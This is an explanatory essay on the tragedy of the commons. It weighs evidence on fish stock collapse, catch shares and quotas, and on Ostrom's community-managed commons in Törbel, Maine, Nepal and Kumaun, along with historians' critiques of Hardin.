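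Northern cod survived the collapse. Canada had planned to close the fishery for two years, but the moratorium lasted until 2024. In June 2026 the fisheries department placed northern cod in its "healthy zone" and raised quotas by 55%, according to VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in 'Healthy Zone,' Quotas Increased in 2J-3KL* (2026). Goodlede's *As Northern cod stocks rebound, Newfoundlanders are expressing cautious optimism* (2026) gives the new limit as 59,000 tonnes, less than a quarter of the 1988 quota. If northern cod have a minimum viable stock, it must lie below the low point of the 1990s. The neighbouring stock off Newfoundland's south coast has not recovered, and Fagan's *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* (2026) reported in November that it was at a record low.

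### How many stocks are overfished

FAO estimated in June 2026 that 37.6% of the world's marine fish stocks are overfished. Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026) reports that FAO assessed 2,665 stocks, compared with about 500 in earlier reports, mainly because it now counts separately many stocks that it used to combine. The previous report's figure was 35.5%, but MSC (2026), a body that certifies seafood, notes that the method has changed, so the rise of 2.1 percentage points may not be real. The long-term rise is much larger, as FAO's figure for 1974 was 10%.

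Large fish stocks are more often fished sustainably than small ones. FAO estimates that 72.6% of the assessed landings in 2023 came from sustainably fished stocks. Manuel Barange, who directs FAO's fisheries division, explains that valuable fish such as tuna attract money for management, while managing a cheap species can cost more than a country can afford. He considers insufficient management a bigger problem than illegal fishing.

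These figures measure the tragedy of the commons only indirectly. FAO calls a stock overfished when it is too small to produce the largest sustainable catch. In the example fishery, a stock of 500 tonnes produces that catch, but rent is highest at 600 tonnes. A stock of 520 tonnes would count as sustainable even though its users were putting in too much effort. Conversely, a stock can be overfished because a government set a bad quota or the sea warmed.

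### Whether catch shares prevent collapse

When only the total catch is limited, each crew still has a reason to race the others for it. By the early 1990s, Alaska's halibut boats were catching a year's quota in two or three days, whatever the weather. In 1995 each boat owner received a fixed share of the quota, and the season grew to about eight months. Anna Birkenbach, David Kaczan and Martin Smith compared 39 American fisheries that had adopted such catch shares with similar ones that had not, and reported in 2017 that the shares generally lengthened the season.

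A longer season benefits fishers, but it does not show that more fish survive. In *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008) tested this with catch records for 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003. By 2003, 121 of them had individual transferable quotas, which are catch shares that owners can sell. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its highest catch up to then. By that measure, about 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed by 2003, and the rate among fisheries with transferable quotas was about half the rate among the rest.

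The raw comparison could mislead, because most quota systems were in a few places, such as Iceland, New Zealand, Australia and Alaska. Costello and his co-authors therefore matched quota fisheries with non-quota fisheries in the same ecosystem or for fish of the same genus or species. The gap shrank from 13.7 percentage points to about 7. The share of non-quota fisheries that had collapsed rose by about 0.5 percentage points a year, and each year under quotas offset roughly that much. They calculated that if every fishery had switched to quotas in 1970, only 9% would have collapsed by 2003.

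That last figure depends on quotas working as well in poor countries with little capacity for enforcement as they did in Iceland. The measure of collapse is also crude, because a fishery may count as collapsed while its stock is growing if the government has cut the catch to let fish recover. Quotas would look better than they are if governments introduced them mainly where fisheries were healthy and fishers had profits to share out, and worse if they introduced them mainly where fisheries were in such trouble that fishers would accept anything.

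Isaksen and Richter (2018), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, repeated the analysis with more than 7,000 combinations of species and national waters, about 4% of which had adopted quotas of some kind. They compared how the risk of collapse changed after quotas were introduced with how it changed elsewhere over the same years. This comparison is valid only if the risk would have followed the same trend in both groups without quotas, but they found that the trends already differed before quotas were introduced. In 1975, 23% of the fisheries that had quotas or later adopted them were overfished, compared with 11% of the rest, and the countries in the quota group were richer and more democratic.

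They responded by controlling for income, population growth, sea temperature and other factors that change over time. They also looked for a factor that makes a country more likely to adopt fishing quotas but is otherwise unrelated to the state of its fish, and chose the country's use of quotas for forests, water, hunting or pollution. This is clever but not conclusive, since a government that likes quotas may also manage its fish better in other ways.

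On average, quotas lowered the probability of collapse by about 7 to 8 percentage points. The benefit appeared only after a decade, reaching 7 points after 15 years, 11 after 20 and 21 after 26. The 26-year estimate is based on the fewest fisheries, because only the earliest adopters had used quotas that long by 2006, when the data end. Quotas worked better where owners could sell them, where the law protected property well, and for valuable or fast-growing fish. Isaksen and Richter found few fisheries with both fast-growing fish and strong legal institutions, so the gains elsewhere may be smaller.

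The evidence is weaker when researchers measure the number of fish instead of catches. Isaksen and Richter found a similar pattern in the small set of stocks with such data, but it was not statistically significant. They cite a study of 20 stocks in which transferable quotas sometimes raised the number of fish and sometimes lowered it. They also cite a study of 15 North American stocks in which quotas made catches steadier without changing their average. Costello and Corbett Grainger later found that transferable quotas helped overexploited stocks but made no difference to healthy ones, which may explain these results. Costello, Lynham and colleagues had already acknowledged in *Economic Incentives and Global Fisheries Sustainability* (2010) that later studies both supported and challenged their result.

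Catch shares probably reduce the risk of collapse, but only modestly and slowly. They cannot make up for a total quota that is too high. Canada gave its offshore cod companies individual allocations in the 1980s, and the stock collapsed anyway. Isaksen and Richter also list drawbacks, including a stronger incentive to throw back less valuable fish and the concentration of quotas among owners who no longer fish.

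### Commons that lasted

Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* describes places where users have restricted their own use of a shared resource for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, written rules for the shared alpine pasture go back to 1483. A 1517 rule forbade citizens to send more cows up the mountain than they could feed through the winter. The limit was easy to check because everyone could see how much hay a neighbour had. An official fined offenders and kept half the money, which rewarded him for catching them. In the theory of monitoring, such a reward keeps theft low where a larger fine alone may not.

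Farmers around Valencia take water from the irrigation canals in turn. The farmer whose turn comes next is usually waiting nearby and notices if his neighbour keeps the gate open too long. At Alanya, in Turkey, fishers drew lots for the fishing sites each September and moved one site along every day, so that everyone got the good sites equally often. They didn't need to hire guards, because a fisher who found a rival at a good site on his own assigned day had a strong reason to object.

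From the long-lived cases Ostrom drew eight design principles. The right-hand column matches each with a difficulty from the theory.

| Principle | Difficulty it addresses |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Newcomers enter until the rent is gone |
| Rules that suit local conditions and divide costs in line with benefits | A limit can exceed what the resource regrows |
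| Users can take part in changing the rules | A distant authority may not know the resource |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | Inspectors take bribes or stop looking |
| Sanctions start small and rise with repeated offences | Honest users sometimes receive fines by mistake |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Users who feel wronged retaliate |
| The government accepts the users' right to organise | Offenders can appeal to the state against local sanctions |
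| In large systems, small groups form part of larger ones | Members of large groups have little to lose by cheating |

Small fines are hard to square with the theory of deterrence. Sethi and Somanathan note that formal penalties in many lasting commons are very low compared with what a rule-breaker gains, so a fisher who thought only of money would pay the fine and keep breaking the rules. Ostrom's explanation is that most users obey as long as they believe that others do. From a small fine, the offender learns that someone noticed, and everyone else learns that the monitoring works. Laboratory experiments have also found this kind of conditional cooperation. Ostrom reported in 2000 that users monitored and punished one another in every known self-organised system that had survived for generations.

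### Lobsters and canals

Maine's lobster fishers impose sanctions without any formal authority. Groups from each harbour claim stretches of sea, although the law gives them no right to do so. An outsider who sets traps there first gets a warning. If he ignores it, someone destroys his gear, usually alone and in secret because destroying gear is a crime. The anthropologist James Acheson studied these groups for many years. Sethi and Somanathan cite his finding that the yearly catch had shown no trend for a quarter of a century and that the catch per unit of effort had also been stable.

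Maine's annual lobster catch rose from around 20 million pounds to more than 130 million in 2016, and has since dropped below 100 million. The fishers' territories existed long before the boom, so they cannot explain it. Biologists point to warmer water and the disappearance of cod, which eat young lobsters. Such changes could mask bad management or exaggerate the benefits of good management, so a stable or rising catch is weak evidence that a set of rules works. State law also protects small lobsters, and Acheson credits the fishers' own norms with making that law effective.

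Irrigation in Nepal allows a better comparison, because farmers run some canals themselves and a government agency runs others. Ostrom, Wai Fung Lam and other colleagues collected data on more than 200 systems. The systems that farmers managed were generally in better repair, produced more crops and carried more water to the fields at the far end. This advantage remained after Lam allowed for differences between the two groups, such as size and terrain.

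Replacing traditional irrigation dams with permanent ones did not always help. Traditional dams of stone, mud and branches wash away, and rebuilding them takes everyone's labour. If a farmer near the dam takes all the water, the farmers downstream may not turn up for the repairs. Suppose the extra water is worth 10 to him and their labour is worth 15. He then does better by sharing the water. If an aid agency replaces the dam with a concrete one, he no longer needs their labour and loses this reason to share. Systems with permanent dams often shared water less equally for this reason, unless other arrangements made the two groups depend on each other.

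### The forests of Kumaun

The forests of Kumaun come closer to a test of the theory, because the government changed the rules twice within 15 years. Sethi and Somanathan describe the case using Somanathan's earlier research. Before the British conquest in 1815, nearly every part of the forest belonged by custom to one village or another, and neighbouring villages recognised the boundaries. Norms governed use within a village, and village councils sometimes set strict rules. Women who cut oak leaves for fodder, for example, had to leave a certain proportion on each branch.

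Between 1911 and 1917 the colonial government took over vast areas of forest to supply pine timber for railways. Villagers responded to the restrictions on their customary use with mass protests and huge fires. In 1925 the government gave way and removed almost every restriction on the oak forests, which were worth less as timber. It opened them to "all bona fide residents of Kumaun" instead of returning them to the villages that had managed them.

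Villagers then began cutting in areas they had previously treated as other people's property, and anyone who broke with custom now had the law on their side. In 1931 the conservator of forests, E. A. Smythies, wrote that "the oak is melting away in Kumaun like an iceberg on the equator."

The model of users who punish one another predicts a sudden loss of restraint once outsiders can ignore the sanctions. The rapid felling right after the 1925 order fits this prediction better than a slow response to rising prices would. But Smythies's remark is not a measurement, and his own department had just lost control of these forests. The villages' norms had also been under strain since the state takeover. Somanathan had studied Kumaun before he helped build the model, so it is not surprising that the model fits the case.

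From 1931 the government let Kumaun villages form forest councils with a legal right to make rules and appoint watchmen. In the model, a community that has lost its enforcers can hardly recover by itself, but many villages did regain control with this support. Somanathan, Prabhakar and Mehta (2009) compared council forests with nearby state forests in the same climate, which makes their study stronger evidence than the story of 1925. They found that the councils conserved the forest no worse than the state, and possibly better, at roughly a tenth of the cost per hectare.

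### Hardin and the historical commons

Historians object that Hardin's pasture, where each herder adds animals without limit, was open access, unlike the commons of European villages. Susan Jane Buck Cox argued this in *No Tragedy on the Commons* (1985). English villagers generally had to hold certain land or live in the parish to graze animals on its common. Many villages also set a stint, a limit on the number of animals each household could keep there. Elsewhere a commoner could graze only as many as he could feed through the winter on his own holding, much as in Törbel, and manorial courts fined those who exceeded the limit. Cox attributed the decline of these commons to agricultural reform, changes in landholding and abuse by the rich, whose wealth let them ignore the rules.

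Hardin's defenders reply that the pasture was a thought experiment about what happens without rules. They say villages with stints support his argument, because their rules are a form of the "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon" that he recommended. Hardin later accepted this reading.

The reply defends the essay's logic but not its account of the past. In 1968 Hardin suggested that shared pastures could survive for centuries because war, poaching and disease kept numbers down, and he left out the rules that governed grazing. Even in 1998 he described a managed commons as "either socialism or the privatism of free enterprise", but Törbel is neither. *Tragedy Revisited* (2018), published in *Science* for the essay's fiftieth anniversary, identifies Ostrom's work as the main challenge to his emphasis on property rights and government regulation. The same mistake had practical consequences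 wherever officials treated a managed commons as unmanaged, as they did in Kumaun.

The old commons may have been inefficient even where stints limited the number of grazing animals. Economists comparing English parishes found that those whose land Parliament enclosed had higher crop yields by 1830 and more unequal landholdings. But enclosure reorganised ploughland as well as pasture, so the higher yields do not show that villagers had been overgrazing.

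### Survivors and failures

Ostrom deliberately chose long-lived cases, the youngest more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000. That choice makes it hard to tell why they lasted. Suppose 100 villages all appointed monitors and drought ruined half of their commons. Every surviving commons would have monitors, but so would every failed one, so monitoring would not explain why some survived.

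Ostrom knew that researchers can more easily visit a commons that still exists, and she also examined failures, including two overfished bays in Turkey and groundwater basins in California. None of the failed cases met more than three of her eight principles, but she knew how each case had ended when she judged which principles it met. In 2010, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies and concluded that the evidence supported the principles well, though the greater ease of studying surviving commons affects their review too.

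Studies of many sites reduce the problem but don't remove it. Clark Gibson, John Williams and Ostrom found in 2005, from data on 178 groups of forest users, that forests were in better condition where users regularly monitored one another. But the condition of the forest could also affect the monitoring, since users have more reason to guard a rich forest. Tanya Hayes compared 163 forests in 2006 and found no significant difference in vegetation between official parks and forests under other kinds of management. But governments often put parks where few people want to farm, so a simple comparison can't show whether protection works.

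Random assignment avoids these difficulties. Tara Slough and colleagues reported in 2021 on trials in six countries, in which they introduced monitoring by residents in 400 randomly chosen communities and compared them with 347 others. The resources included forests and groundwater. Most of the 400 communities took up regular monitoring, and over about a year their residents used the shared resource less than those in the other communities. The effect was modest, but the researchers know that monitoring caused it. A year is too short to show whether residents will keep monitoring after the organisers leave, whereas the evidence from Törbel spans centuries.
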